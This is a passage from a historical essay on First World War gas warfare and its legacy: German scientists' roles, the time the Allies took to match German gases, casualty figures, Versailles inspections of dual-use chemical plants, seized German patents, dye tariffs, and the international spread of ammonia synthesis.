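Haber's offer gave younger scientists already in uniform a way out of the ordinary trenches. He recruited James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, all later Nobel laureates. The posting was not always safe, since the gas troops worked at the front and some of the scientists tested masks by breathing poison in a sealed chamber. Haber plainly enjoyed the problem, and told Duisberg in 1919 that ordinary warfare was like draughts and gas had turned it into chess.

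Some scientists objected, but few did so publicly. The chemist Emil Fischer, who had recommended the Haber process to the War Ministry, expected other countries to copy any gas that Germany used. According to Friedrich, Fischer privately hoped that Haber would fail. He nevertheless stayed on the army's gas committee. The physicist Max Born refused to join the gas work and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead.

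Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist who taught in Zurich, argued in print in 1917 that Germany could not win against the Allies' greater industrial strength. In 1919 he published an appeal against gas warfare in the journal of the International Red Cross. Haber accused him of harming Germany when it was at its weakest. Staudinger could speak more freely than most because he lived in a neutral country. Chemists in Germany who shared his view may have kept quiet.

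Popular accounts often count Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, among the objectors. She was the first woman to earn a doctorate in chemistry at the University of Breslau, and marriage had largely ended her scientific work. She shot herself with Haber's army pistol on the night of 1–2 May 1915, after a party to celebrate the gas attack at Ypres. Gerit von Leitner's 1993 biography made her widely known as a pacifist who died in protest against gas.

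Friedrich finds little evidence for this. In a letter three and a half months before her death, Immerwahr wrote that she wanted to be useful to her country and knew too little about foreign affairs to discuss the politics of the war. Letters that Meitner and Hahn's wife, Edith, wrote just after Immerwahr's death point to unhappiness in her marriage. She had also lost two close friends, her former doctoral supervisor and Sackur.

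Friedrich works at the institute now named after Haber, but he includes the horrors of gas among the possible causes and does not claim to have settled the matter. The few surviving sources do not support the story of a public protest, and they do not show what she privately thought of Ypres.

### How long the Allies needed

France, Britain and later the United States had to respond to German gases without a comparable dye industry. The time they took is a rough measure of the advantage that industry gave Germany.

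| Weapon | First large use | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine cloud | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months |
| Shells with lethal lung gas | France, February 1916 | Germany, March 1916 | Weeks |
| Mustard gas | Germany, July 1917 | France, June 1918 | 11 months |
| Mustard gas | Germany, July 1917 | Britain and the United States, mass production from September 1918 | 14 months |

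Britain took two months to find a supplier of chlorine because its generals knew little about the country's chemical industry. The supplier then delivered only three-quarters of the gas the generals wanted for the battle of Loos. On the day of the attack, 25 September 1915, the wind was weak, and part of the cloud hung over the British trenches. Over three days the British gassed more than 2,600 of their own men, though only seven died.

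France started from a weaker position because it had imported its chlorine and bromine from Germany and had lost much of its chemical industry to the German invasion. But by July 1915 it had put research, production and supply under one service in Paris, and from August it built new chlorine plants, ten of them by 1917. French gunners surprised the Germans with phosgene shells at Verdun. The Germans replied within weeks with diphosgene, a related gas that their firms found less dangerous to make and load. They must already have been preparing it, so the short gap in the table makes their response look somewhat faster than it was.

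Mustard gas is the best test, because the Allies knew almost at once what they had to make. The Germans first fired it near Ypres on the night of 12–13 July 1917. British officers recovered unexploded shells the next day, and by 16 July chemists had identified the substance by comparing the contents with an entry in Beilstein, the standard German handbook of organic compounds. The French took another eleven months to bring it into use, and the British took about fourteen to begin mass production. They spent almost all of that time learning to manufacture the liquid and fill shells with it safely.

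Haber had foreseen roughly this interval. In 1917 he advised the army to use mustard gas only if it could win within a year, because Germany's position would be hopeless once the Allies had the gas. Germany had no good defence against it. Soldiers needed rubberized suits or at least fresh uniforms, and the blockaded country was short of rubber and cloth.

The lack of a dye industry explains only part of the delay. France had less industry than Britain but succeeded three months earlier, and its central gas service is a likely reason. Britain did not put its gas work under one department until October 1917. The comparison therefore reflects organization as well as chemistry, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated.

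The United States had no system for making war gas when it entered the war in April 1917, but it used money and scale to make up for its lack of experience. The government recruited several thousand chemists and, after disappointing results with private suppliers, built its own works at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, which began operating in the summer of 1918. At the armistice in November, the country could make 900 tons of mustard gas a month and planned to reach 4,000 by January 1919. Germany had made less than 8,000 tons in the whole war, an amount the United States would have matched in about two months at the planned rate.

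Germany's industry had therefore given it a lead of about a year in mustard gas, the most difficult gas to make. A lead that long could matter a great deal in a war, but it could not last once a large economy decided to catch up. The Allies needed more than the seven months BASF had spent on its Oppau project, because they had to build the mustard gas plants first.

### What gas did to the armies

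Estimates of gas casualties vary widely. The most quoted come from Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical warfare officer, who put the toll at about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million casualties. Jones puts the number of victims at half a million. Russia probably accounts for much of the difference, because Prentiss attributed over a third of his total to it on weak evidence. Faith, in *Gas Warfare*, limits his table of losses to nations with dependable data.

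Even on Prentiss's figures, gas caused less than 1 per cent of the war's deaths, which numbered at least 10 million. Artillery and trench mortars caused almost 60 per cent. If about 20 million more people were wounded, gas caused roughly 4 per cent of all casualties, or under 2 per cent on Jones's figure.

Prentiss estimated that 4.3 per cent of gas casualties died, against 24 per cent of men with other battle injuries. But his own totals imply a gas death rate of about 7 per cent. The 4.3 per cent figure seems to leave out Russia, whose troops had poor masks and died in much greater numbers. From mid-1916, respirators reliably protected soldiers who put them on in time against chlorine and phosgene.

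By the end of the war, the armies were using more gas than the averages suggest. By an American official's count, gas caused 20 to 30 per cent of American battle casualties in 1918. 1914-1918-online says almost 30 per cent of German shells contained gas at the end of the war, while Friedrich says about half. The two figures may cover different months, or one may count shells made and the other shells fired. German gunners turned to gas partly because high explosives were scarce, so the share of gas shells does not show that they thought gas was the better weapon.

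Gas forced men to fight in masks, silenced enemy gun crews and, in the case of mustard gas, kept troops off contaminated ground for days. It helped the Germans and Austrians break the Italian line at Caporetto in October 1917. But it did not decide any campaign on the Western Front, and Friedrich accepts the description of gases as "weapons of harassment". Some British and American gas officers thought that new American production might have made gas decisive in 1919, had the war continued.

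Governments that considered giving up gas after 1918 would therefore be giving up a weapon that had injured and frightened a great many soldiers but, unlike high explosives, had won very little.

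## Inspecting German chemical plants under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919, allowed the country only a small army and was meant to shrink its arms industry to match. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, an annotated text of the arms clauses, includes four articles that affected chemical firms directly.

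| Article | What Germany had to do | Deadline once the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Make war material only in factories that the Allies had approved, and close all others | Three months |
| 169 | Surrender surplus arms and any "special plant intended for the manufacture of military material" | Two months |
| 171 | Neither make nor import poison gas, or materials specially intended for making, storing or using it | None |
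| 172 | Disclose the nature and manufacture of all explosives and toxic substances it had used or prepared for the war | Three months |

The treaty took effect on 10 January 1920, so the last of these deadlines fell in April.

### Fertilizer works or munitions works?

None of the four articles specified what to do with a plant that served both civilian and military purposes. They referred only to what a factory made or was intended to make. After the armistice, BASF's ammonia works at Oppau and Leuna could make fertilizer again while keeping their capacity to support explosives production.

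The fullest contemporary discussion of the problem came from Victor Lefebure, a British gas officer who had been the liaison with the French on chemical warfare. Lefebure (1923), in *The Riddle of the Rhine*, a book first published in 1921, argued that both kinds of plant fell under the treaty. IG factories had filled half of Germany's shells, he wrote, and it made no difference that the contents came from dye and fertilizer works. (The IG was the alliance that the main dye firms had formed in 1916, before their full merger.)

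Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, wrote in his preface to Lefebure's book that German factories could switch to war products by "a simple modification in reactions". He expected that a shortage of soldiers and guns would make Germany more inclined to use gas, and he wanted France to prepare for it. Field Marshal Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, declined to say whether anyone could prevent an enemy from using gas, but he commended Lefebure's case for continued research and a stronger British dye industry.

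The German firms replied that the ammonia works would feed people. German soil had lacked enough nitrogen for four years, and the country could not easily pay for Chilean nitrate. Carl Bosch could press the industry's case in person because he went to Versailles as an expert with the German delegation.

Lefebure accepted that this was a strong argument, but he thought it justified only part of the capacity. He cited a German newspaper's estimate that the finished Haber plants could fix 300,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Including other domestic sources, he estimated Germany's capacity at more than 400,000 tons, nearly twice its pre-war consumption. He proposed that Germany keep only the plants its farms could be shown to need, and use their output only for farming. His estimate of the surplus depended on farmers using about as much nitrogen as before the war, but they might well use more if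 it became cheap and plentiful.

The Allies left the ammonia and dye works standing, and France obtained a licence to build its own ammonia plants. They did demolish plants that had no peacetime purpose. Meinzer, in *"Productive Collateral" or "Economic Sense?"*, found no dispute over these, the most important of which were Bayer's wartime explosives plants. Johnson (2015), in *Chemistry, Engineering, and Rationalisation in Germany*, describes the related "preparedness plants" that firms built from 1916 to give Germany a permanent capacity in war chemicals. The Allies had most of them dismantled, but Johnson considers them an important precedent for later technologies that Germans deliberately designed for dual use. The settlement gave firms a reason to design plants for dual use, since a plant with a convincing civilian use was much more likely to survive.

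### What the inspectors could see

In February 1919, before the treaty existed, a mission of Allied chemists led by Brigadier-General Harold Hartley toured factories along the Rhine in occupied Germany. Winston Churchill, then war secretary, confirmed to the British Parliament that the mission had clearly established a close connection between making toxic substances and making synthetic dyes (Hansard, 1920).

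Bayer had done little to hide its war work at Leverkusen. One American visitor found a room that the company had decorated during the war with pictures of gas production, shell filling and mask assembly. Learning what the plant could do next was much harder. Members of one mission asked to see where Bayer made p-amidophenol, an important dye and photographic chemical. Their guides took them to a large building full of assorted equipment and explained that the company avoided equipment that could make only one product.

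BASF was less welcoming at Oppau. Lieutenant McConnel, a US naval officer, reported that the staff were polite but sullen, and that they tolerated a quick look round but strongly objected to a detailed inspection. On his third day they told him they would complain formally to the Peace Conference if he stayed much longer.

BASF had a commercial reason to object to the inspections, because British, American and French specialists wanted the ammonia process for their own countries. Meinzer describes some of their methods as illegal. The British and American investigations at Oppau apparently achieved little, and Britain got the technology only after two former BASF employees sold stolen blueprints to the firm Brunner Mond. A company protecting a valuable process would have obstructed inspectors in much the same way as one hiding a weapons programme, so the Allies could infer little about BASF's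 intentions from its secrecy.

Once the treaty took effect, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission took charge, with its headquarters in Berlin. The U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* sets out its very wide legal powers. Members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, alone or in groups. The German government had to tell them where its arms factories were and how they operated, and hand over any documents the commission thought necessary. It also had to provide labour for demolition and pay for the commission, which cost it 21.8 million gold marks by the time the inspectors left.

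The commission's mandate was narrower than its right of entry. Article 203 placed under Allied control only the military clauses that had a deadline, such as those requiring Germany to close unapproved factories and surrender surplus weapons. The ban on poison gas in Article 171 had no deadline. On a strict reading, therefore, the commission was there to supervise one-time disarmament tasks, and the treaty provided no standing inspectorate to check in later years that Germany was still not making gas.

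The Allies worked out a practical test of dual use for movable goods. From 1920 the commission picked out war material that had a purely industrial use, and the Reparation Commission sold it and credited Germany with the proceeds. By the end of 1922 these sales had brought in about 45 million gold marks. In June 1922 the Allied ambassadors made concessions on vehicles, railway equipment, tools and clothing other than uniforms. This worked because an army lorry, unlike an ammonia plant, loses most of its military value when a civilian firm buys it.

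The commission destroyed weapons in huge numbers, but its inspectors seem to have dealt much less with the industry behind them. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced that Germany had handed over 59,897 guns and heavy barrels, 130,558 machine guns and 174,000 gas masks. His list included only 2,500 machines from the war industry and had no entry for chemical plants. It cannot be complete, since the Allies had certainly dismantled explosives works. But Hitler was justifying rearmament on the ground that Germany had already disarmed, so he had no reason to leave much out.

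Inspections also depended on German cooperation. Holders of war material had been obstructive from the start. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, Germany largely stopped cooperating, and the commission did not begin another general inspection until September 1924. French troops stayed on the left bank of the Rhine until 1930, which gave France separate access to BASF, the only one of the three large dye firms there. In May 1923 they occupied the Ludwigshafen works and its main dye store and confiscated products. BASF's *1925 / Foundation of IG Farbenindustrie AG*, part of the company's published history, lists the occupation and the dismantling of factories among the reasons for the company's slow recovery. The French occupied the works to collect reparations, and the occupation did not establish whether it was an arsenal.

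### Lefebure's case for spreading production

Lefebure thought that better inspectors would not have solved the problem, because the real weapon was latent war potential. An industry could have that potential even if its owners had no military plans, which is why he called the German dye monopoly a menace "however free from suspicion" its directors might be.

Lefebure first compared gas with guns and tanks. A heavy gun needs special parts, special factories and trained crews, so a country that makes guns in quantity is likely to be noticed. A new war gas can come from ordinary research with a few beakers. Chemists had discovered phosgene in 1811 and mustard gas by 1860 without looking for weapons. Lefebure wrote that an inspector might sit at the next bench and never know that a colleague was working on anything other than a new dye.

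Production was no easier to detect. He asked readers to imagine a gas made in four steps, only the last of which gives a poisonous product. The first three would make ordinary intermediates for dyes, drugs or photographic chemicals. A firm could store the third product openly and carry out the last step when war came. It could also run all four steps in closed equipment and pass the gas into a container that was easy to hide.

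The Leverkusen works showed how hard inspection would be. It had about twenty large blocks, and a single block might be making a hundred compounds at once, each in several stages. Much of the material moved between closed vessels, so inspectors would have had to take chemical samples along the way. They would have needed to know the processes as well as the factory's staff did, and to learn most of its commercial secrets. Leverkusen was also the best-organized works of its kind that Lefebure knew, so other plants would be harder to inspect. If a government trusted its industry to convert quickly, it would not need to make any gas in peacetime, and inspectors would have none to find.

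He therefore dismissed the ban in Article 171 as worthless on its own. Demolishing the whole organic chemical industry would have worked, but the world needed its dyes and drugs. He proposed spreading production among the main countries so that none had a monopoly. The League of Nations would use its members' reports on their industries to identify the industry most critical for war, and would then prevent any one country from controlling it.

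Lefebure overstated how quickly factories could convert. He wrote that many German plants could begin making large tonnages of gas within forty days, and some within hours. That speed was plausible for chlorine, but the conversion of Oppau had taken about seven months. If other governments were watching, months might be enough time for them to notice and respond.

He also wrote mainly about plants, although trained people were just as important and the arms clauses did not limit the number of chemists. According to Johnson's figures, German universities and technical colleges produced 362 chemistry graduates in 1913–14 and 941 in 1923–24, when the industry could no longer employ them all.

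### Did he argue for his own industry?

Lefebure admitted in the preface that by the time he finished the book, he had a connection with the British dye industry. He also conceded that his remedy would benefit Germany's competitors, but he insisted that disarmament was too important for this objection to count unless it disproved his case.

The book's timing invited suspicion. Its preface, signed in October 1920, mentioned laws then before Allied parliaments. The question that Churchill answered the next month also linked Hartley's findings to the development of British dye-making. The US State Department's *Annex VI (1 to 5)* records that a British act of 1920 regulated dye imports for the next ten years. The book's American publisher, the Chemical Foundation, held German chemical patents that the US government had seized, and it licensed them to American firms.

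Lefebure's figures for dyes show how he mixed commercial and military arguments. In 1913 Germany made 135,000 of the world's 163,000 tons. By 1918 other countries had raised their output from 28,000 to 86,000 tons. If world demand stayed the same, Germany would need to supply only 77,000 tons, leaving almost 60,000 tons of its capacity unused. Lefebure concluded that the Allies could destroy the plants built for gas and explosives without harming trade. He assumed that the new Allied dye works would stay open, but a German manufacturer could equally have argued that those works were the surplus. Lefebure also complained that Germany was using its extra nitrogen to win back export markets, a commercial grievance that had little to do with gas.

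He remained interested in the subject after the dispute over dyes. Westphalia Press' *Chemical Strategy in Peace and War* (2013), a publisher's note on a reprint, says that he became a successful businessman, invented several building materials and published another book, *Scientific Disarmament*, in 1931. He was therefore probably not just a lobbyist.

Other experts also reached his main technical conclusion. The Trench's historical essay *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* quotes a subcommittee of the Washington arms conference, which reported in January 1922 that several war gases had too many peacetime uses for anyone to restrict their manufacture. Some members thought laws might limit the quantities, but most considered even this impractical. The subcommittee was hardly neutral, since the American experts wanted no restrictions on gas warfare, but Allied visitors had met the same difficulty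 at Leverkusen.

Lefebure's remedy is more doubtful than his diagnosis, because more countries would be able to make gas if Britain, France and the United States all built large dye industries. He accepted this because he feared surprise more than he feared an increase in the number of countries that could make gas. A rival with its own dye works might have responded to mustard gas much sooner than the Allies did. His plan could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would create a balance of power in chemical weapons, even though he called it disarmament.

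### Gas work abroad and the end of control

Article 171 banned the manufacture of gas "in Germany". The best-known evasions took place abroad, and the large dye firms did not lead them. Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemist who had worked in the wartime gas programme, founded a company in Hamburg after the war. In the early 1920s he helped Spain start producing mustard gas near Madrid, and Spanish forces used the gas against rebels in Morocco.

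The German army also wanted a source of gas beyond the reach of Allied inspectors. In 1923 it backed an agreement for Stoltzenberg to equip a plant near Samara in the Soviet Union to make mustard gas and phosgene under a joint company called Bersol. The plant never worked properly, and the partners had abandoned the arrangement by early 1927. Stoltzenberg had the army's support and knew the chemistry, but he lacked the engineers and equipment of a firm like Bayer or BASF. His failure supports Lefebure's view that the important capacity lay in the large civilian works.

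In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on Germany's secret military work in the Soviet Union, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann then described it in the German parliament. The Allies still went ahead with ending military inspections. They had improved relations with Germany through the Locarno treaties of 1925, and Germany had joined the League in September 1926. Under a protocol of 12 December they agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left on 31 January 1927. The last issues to be settled were fortifications and war material. Article 213 still allowed the League's Council to order investigations in Germany, but it never did.

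Johnson and MacLeod (2006) called their history of chemical disarmament between 1919 and 1926 *The War the Victors Lost*. The title fairly describes the attempt to disarm the industry, because the Allies left the dye and ammonia works capable of wartime production and found no lasting way to monitor them. It is too harsh as a judgement on disarming Germany of chemical weapons. The commission and the earlier demolitions made it hard for Germany to produce gas openly at home, which gave the army more reason to pay for a plant near Samara instead of ordering the gas from Leverkusen.

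From 1928 to 1933 German and Soviet specialists tested gas weapons together at Tomka, a secret site near the Volga. In May 1928 a tank of phosgene burst at Stoltzenberg's works in Hamburg, killing at least ten people. The inspectors had left more than a year earlier. Even if they had found the tank, they might have had trouble objecting to it, because phosgene was still commonly used to make dyes.

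## Rival industries: seized patents, tariffs and the spread of ammonia synthesis

Allied inspectors could do little about Germany's chemical capacity, but Allied governments could build up their own industries. They used seized patents and protected markets to do this for dyes. Ammonia was harder to copy because only BASF knew how to make it on a large scale, and the company did not want to share the process.

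### German patents under American ownership

Before the war, German firms used patents to hold the American market. Between 1900 and 1910 they received 70 per cent of all US patents for synthetic organic compounds, according to Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*. O'Reilly (2015), reviewing Steen's 2014 book in *Kathryn Steen, The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry*, describes a deliberate strategy of taking out dye patents that would stop anyone else from making a similar product.

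The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American companies use enemy-owned patents for the war effort. In March 1918 Congress allowed the Alien Property Custodian, the official who held enemy property, to sell it. A week before the armistice, Congress authorized the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents.

The Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, wanted American firms to use the patents widely, but an auction might have delivered the patents to speculators. Under his direction, officials planned a company called the Chemical Foundation, which was incorporated in Delaware in February 1919. Chemical and dye manufacturers bought the shares, but five trustees held all the votes, and the charter limited dividends to 6 per cent. The foundation had to offer American firms non-exclusive licences on equal terms and could spend its surplus only on advancing chemistry in the United States.

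By 1921 the foundation owned 4,764 patents, 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights. It had paid $271,850 for them all, or about $57 per patent if the trademarks and copyrights are ignored. It collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, even though it charged less than the market rate.

The patents also helped keep German goods out of the United States. As Steen explains in *Creating a Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry in the United States, 1914-1930*, the foundation could stop German firms from exporting products covered by their former patents, but more often it charged them a steep fee.

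In 1922, under a new administration, the Justice Department sued to undo the sale. It alleged that manufacturers had built a monopoly during the war, feared German competition, and had tricked officials into handing over the patents at nominal prices. It looked bad that industry representatives had helped to list the patents for seizure, and that Francis Garvan, Palmer's successor as Custodian, had signed the transfers for the government while he was president of the foundation that received them.

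The foundation nevertheless won in all three courts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), Justice Pierce Butler accepted the lower courts' finding that nobody had proved fraud or conspiracy. He assumed that the price was far below the patents' value, but wrote that this did not make the sale unlawful, because Congress could have confiscated enemy property without paying anything. He also held that a criminal statute against self-dealing by officials did not apply to a wartime sale of this kind. The judges settled who owned the patents without having to decide whether the country needed a dye industry for its defence.

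### The tariffs of 1921 and 1922

A licence was of little use if German dyes undersold the American product. President Woodrow Wilson and the Democrats in Congress generally opposed new tariffs, but they made an exception for dyes in 1916 because of wartime shortages. The emergency tariff of May 1921 went further and barred foreign dyes if American makers could supply an equivalent on reasonable terms.

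The Fordney-McCumber Tariff of September 1922 replaced this embargo with a duty on dyes of 60 per cent plus 7 cents a pound. The percentage fell to 45 after two years. The method of calculation mattered more than these high rates. When an imported dye competed with an American one, customs officers applied the percentage to the American selling price rather than the price of the import.

Suppose an American dye sold for $1.00 a pound and its German equivalent arrived at 50 cents. The duty would be 67 cents, bringing the German dye's price to $1.17. To undersell the American firm, the German exporter would have to charge less than 33 cents before duty, or less than 48 cents even at the lower rate after 1924. If the American firm raised its price, the duty on the German dye would rise too.

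The law also required customs officers to collect detailed information on chemical imports. *A Tariff to Dye For*, Steen's study of the 1922 law, describes how the main trade association worked closely with these officers to apply the rules to the industry's advantage. By her account, the tariff essentially kept out any German dye that had an American rival.

### Britain licenses imports

Britain had also taken over German chemical property during the war. Hoechst's indigo works at Ellesmere Port, for example, went to the Manchester dye maker Levinstein. In 1919 Levinstein merged with British Dyes, which the government had helped set up in 1915, to form the British Dyestuffs Corporation. The state held shares in the new company.

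A court ruled in December 1919 that the British government had no legal power to keep German dyes out, and imports rose sharply the next year. Parliament responded with the Dyestuffs (Import Regulation) Act 1920, which banned imports of synthetic dyes and their intermediates for ten years except under licence from the Board of Trade. A committee of dye users, dye makers and outsiders advised on the licences. A textile firm could get a licence for a German dye if British makers had no suitable equivalent. By the end of the 1920s British works supplied most of the home market.

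In December 1926, a year after the German firms merged into IG Farben, British Dyestuffs joined three larger companies to form Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). The others were the alkali and ammonia producer Brunner Mond, the explosives maker Nobel Industries, and United Alkali. Britain now had one company making dyes, ammonia and explosives, the same combination in German industry that had worried Lefebure.

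### National security or protectionism?

The security case began with the argument that a dye industry could convert to war production, which Allied investigators had largely confirmed. Lefebure added that countries without strong organic chemical industries would need "cumbersome and burdensome chemical warfare establishments" instead. A dye works at least covered its costs in peacetime. Palmer, whom Lefebure quotes, was more worried about trade and warned that Germany could use its foreign markets to carry on "a war after the war".

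Critics thought the industry was using the war to protect its profits. Textile and paper manufacturers had long opposed dye tariffs because the tariffs would make their dyes more expensive. The Justice Department made much the same charge as the critics in its complaint against the Chemical Foundation, since the firms that had gained from the absence of German competitors were now shaping the rules for those competitors' return. The foundation also spent part of its licence income on lobbying for the industry.

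The critics were right that the protection was much broader than defence required. The 1922 tariff covered a fashionable colour for stockings as well as an intermediate for explosives. Supporters could answer that the firms had to sell ordinary dyes to keep their chemists and plants between wars. This is a reasonable argument for some protection, but it sets no limit on how much or for how long. The American dye industry relied on the tariff for most of the century. Steen writes that the industry shrivelled over the two decades after the tariff came down in the 1960s.

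She also shows that firms that had struggled with dyes gained a lasting knowledge of organic chemistry from the effort. American companies later led in plastics and synthetic fibres such as nylon. The policy failed to create a competitive dye industry, but it probably helped create the broad capacity in organic chemistry that the security argument required.

### Did the seized patents increase American invention?

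The economists Moser and Voena tried to separate the effect of the confiscated patents from everything else that helped American chemistry after 1918. Tariffs, better universities and the wartime absence of German competitors affected the whole industry, but American firms licensed the patents in only some fields. Moser and Voena therefore compared those fields with the rest.

They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into the patent office's 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms licensed 727 of the confiscated patents, which fell into 336 of these subclasses. The basic equation was:

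American patents = a + β × (licensed subclass × after 1918) + γ × foreign patents + subclass effect + year effect + error

Each observation is one subclass in one year. The subclass effect removes permanent differences between subclasses, and the year effect removes changes that affected all subclasses equally. The coefficient β is the number of extra American patents per year in a licensed subclass after 1918. This difference-in-differences method works if licensed and unlicensed subclasses would have followed the same trend without licensing. Moser and Voena found no systematic difference between their prewar trends.

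They estimated β at 0.151, or 0.255 without the control for foreign patents. The average subclass had 0.619 American patents per year after the war, so the increase was between about 24 and 40 per cent. When they dropped subclasses that the patent office had created after 1919, the increase was 16 per cent. Their abstract gives 20 per cent as the overall figure.

The foundation granted most licences between 1919 and 1922, but the full gain appeared only in patents granted from 1931 onward. If we allow two or three years for the patent office to process an application, inventors needed six to nine years to make full use of the licences.

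American firms chose which patents to license, and the evidence suggests they chose fields where they were weak rather than fields that were already promising. Before the war, Americans had held 85 per cent of the patents in subclasses where confiscated patents were available, but only 50 per cent in those where firms took a licence. When Moser and Voena repeated the analysis with every available enemy patent, licensed or not, each one added 0.055 American patents a year, compared with 0.072 for each licence. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no increase in the same fields.

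The foundation used its patents to restrict German imports, which gave American firms extra protection in the fields those patents covered. Some of the increase may have come from this protection and not from learning how German inventions worked, and these tests do not rule that out. Moser and Voena's separate analysis of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that learning did matter, since a licence held by Du Pont had about four times the effect on Du Pont's own inventions as a licence held by another firm. Patent counts also do not measure how much dye or any other product a country could make.

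The seizure did not weaken German research for long. In the chemical classes that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 US patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser examined patents in Germany itself and found that the American licensing was associated with a 28 per cent increase in German invention. O'Reilly writes that within a decade the German firms had recovered everything they had lost in 1918. This may be true of their patents and business connections, but they had not regained their share of the American dye market, which the tariff still protected.

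### Why the patents did not teach firms to make dyes

A patent is supposed to disclose an invention in exchange for a temporary monopoly, but German firms had disclosed as little as they could. BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail in its ammonia patents but avoided saying which catalysts it used or how it prepared them. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent.

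Even with Bayer's American production equipment and patents, the Winthrop Chemical Company could not work out how to make 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont also struggled at first, and its first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green.

Steen found that the hardest step was moving from a laboratory to a full-size plant. Managers would discover after many trials that stirring a vat five revolutions a minute faster gave a better product, a detail that patents were unlikely to mention. Du Pont put tens of millions of dollars of its wartime explosives profits into dyes before it mastered them, and firms with less money often failed.

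American companies acquired most of the missing knowledge by hiring people. Steen's *Confiscated commerce*, a study of the American companies that imported German chemicals, describes how their skilled employees moved to the new dye firms when the war ruined the import trade. Many were of German descent and had faced anti-German hostility. Immigrant chemists helped too, as did workers who had made TNT and picric acid during the war. Companies also paid for university fellowships to train more chemists. These methods worked slowly, which probably explains much of the delay that Moser and Voena found.

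### BASF keeps ammonia to itself

Governments wanted ammonia plants for both food and defence, and Germany had shown that they could work. But BASF refused to license the process widely after the war. *First Steps*, a history of ammonia synthesis in the United States (Travis, 2021), reports that the company hoped to control the world market in nitrogen fertilizer and to use the process as a bargaining tool in deals abroad. BASF discussed an American plant with Du Pont, but the talks failed.

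France was the main exception. Bosch wanted to save the Oppau and Leuna works from demolition, and the French wanted the technology. In November 1919 BASF agreed to provide the process and help build a French plant in return for payment, and France stopped pressing for the works to close. The agreement also helped to end BASF's monopoly. The state-owned plant at Toulouse did not start until 1927, by which time French companies were already making ammonia by another method.

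British investigators visited Oppau in 1919, and specialists from Brunner Mond among them took samples of the catalyst. The historian Meinzer thought that such visits achieved little, but Travis thinks they achieved more. Brunner Mond then shared what it had learned with the American firm Solvay Process, because both made soda under licence from the same Belgian company, which required them to exchange technical information. American officers also visited and probably took samples without permission.

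A great deal of engineering remained to be done, even with samples and stolen blueprints. The British government had chosen Billingham, in north-east England, for a wartime nitrogen plant, but the plant was unfinished when the war ended. Brunner Mond bought the site in 1920 and made its first ammonia there in December 1924, more than five years after the visit to Oppau.

### New processes from France and Italy

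BASF's refusal encouraged inventors elsewhere to develop their own methods. The French engineer Georges Claude ran his process at about 1,000 atmospheres, and the Italian chemist Luigi Casale ran his at up to 850, compared with about 200 in the early Haber plants. Giacomo Fauser developed another process in Italy with the chemical company Montecatini.

If we again treat the gases as ideal, raising the pressure from 200 to 800 atmospheres at 500 °C increases the equilibrium share of ammonia from about 17 to about 38 per cent. In practice, Casale converted 15 to 18 per cent of the gas on each pass, compared with 5 to 8 per cent in the Haber process. He could therefore use smaller equipment and a less active catalyst.

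The reactor could overheat or burst. Claude sent the gas through several reactors in a row without recycling it, which required special steels, and he had trouble with cracks. Casale used the cold incoming gas to cool the outer shell, so ordinary steel was strong enough. He also left a little ammonia in the recycled gas, which slowed the reaction and kept the catalyst from getting too hot.

Casale's career shows how closely branches of chemistry were connected. He had studied gas reactions in Berlin with Walther Nernst, who had disputed Haber's early results. During the war he worked on poison gas in Naples until a toxic mercury compound injured him in 1917. He then turned to ammonia. *The Early Development of the Casale Process* (Francisci and Travis, 2024) traces how he developed the process at two small companies despite lawsuits and a shortage of electricity. The local cyanamide producer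 saw him as a threat and helped restrict his power supply.

Italy had little coal, so Casale made hydrogen by passing electricity through water. The method suited other countries with hydroelectric power and no coal. In April 1921 he founded a company in Switzerland to license the process. Unlike BASF, he also sold customers the reactors and compressors.

Casale's first licensee was the Japanese industrialist Noguchi Shitagau, whose plant at Nobeoka was running by the autumn of 1923. Noguchi's company ordered two more reactors within about two months of starting up. It later built a much larger works at Hungnam in Korea, then a Japanese colony. The Soviet Union also bought Casale equipment for its first plant.

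| Country | First ammonia plant | Process | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Oppau | Haber | September 1913 |
| Italy | Terni (pilot plant) | Casale | About 1920 |
| United States | Syracuse, New York | General Chemical | August 1921 |
| France | La Grande Paroisse, near Paris | Claude | Early 1920s |
| Japan | Nobeoka | Casale | Autumn 1923 |
| Britain | Billingham | Modified Haber | December 1924 |
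| Soviet Union | Chernorechensk | Casale | About 1928 |

### Why the United States was slow

The United States had more money than any of these countries. During the war the government built two nitrogen plants near Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The smaller one, paid for from the $20 million that Congress had set aside in 1916, used a version of ammonia synthesis from the General Chemical Company and never worked properly. The other cost far more and needed separate wartime funds. It made cyanamide by a proven method but was ready only at about the time of the armistice. Congress argued over what to do with the site until 1933, then handed it to the new Tennessee Valley Authority.

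General Chemical solved its main problems by 1919, and a joint venture with Solvay Process opened the Syracuse plant in 1921. At first the plant could make only nine tons of ammonia a day, compared with about 400 at Leuna at the end of the war.

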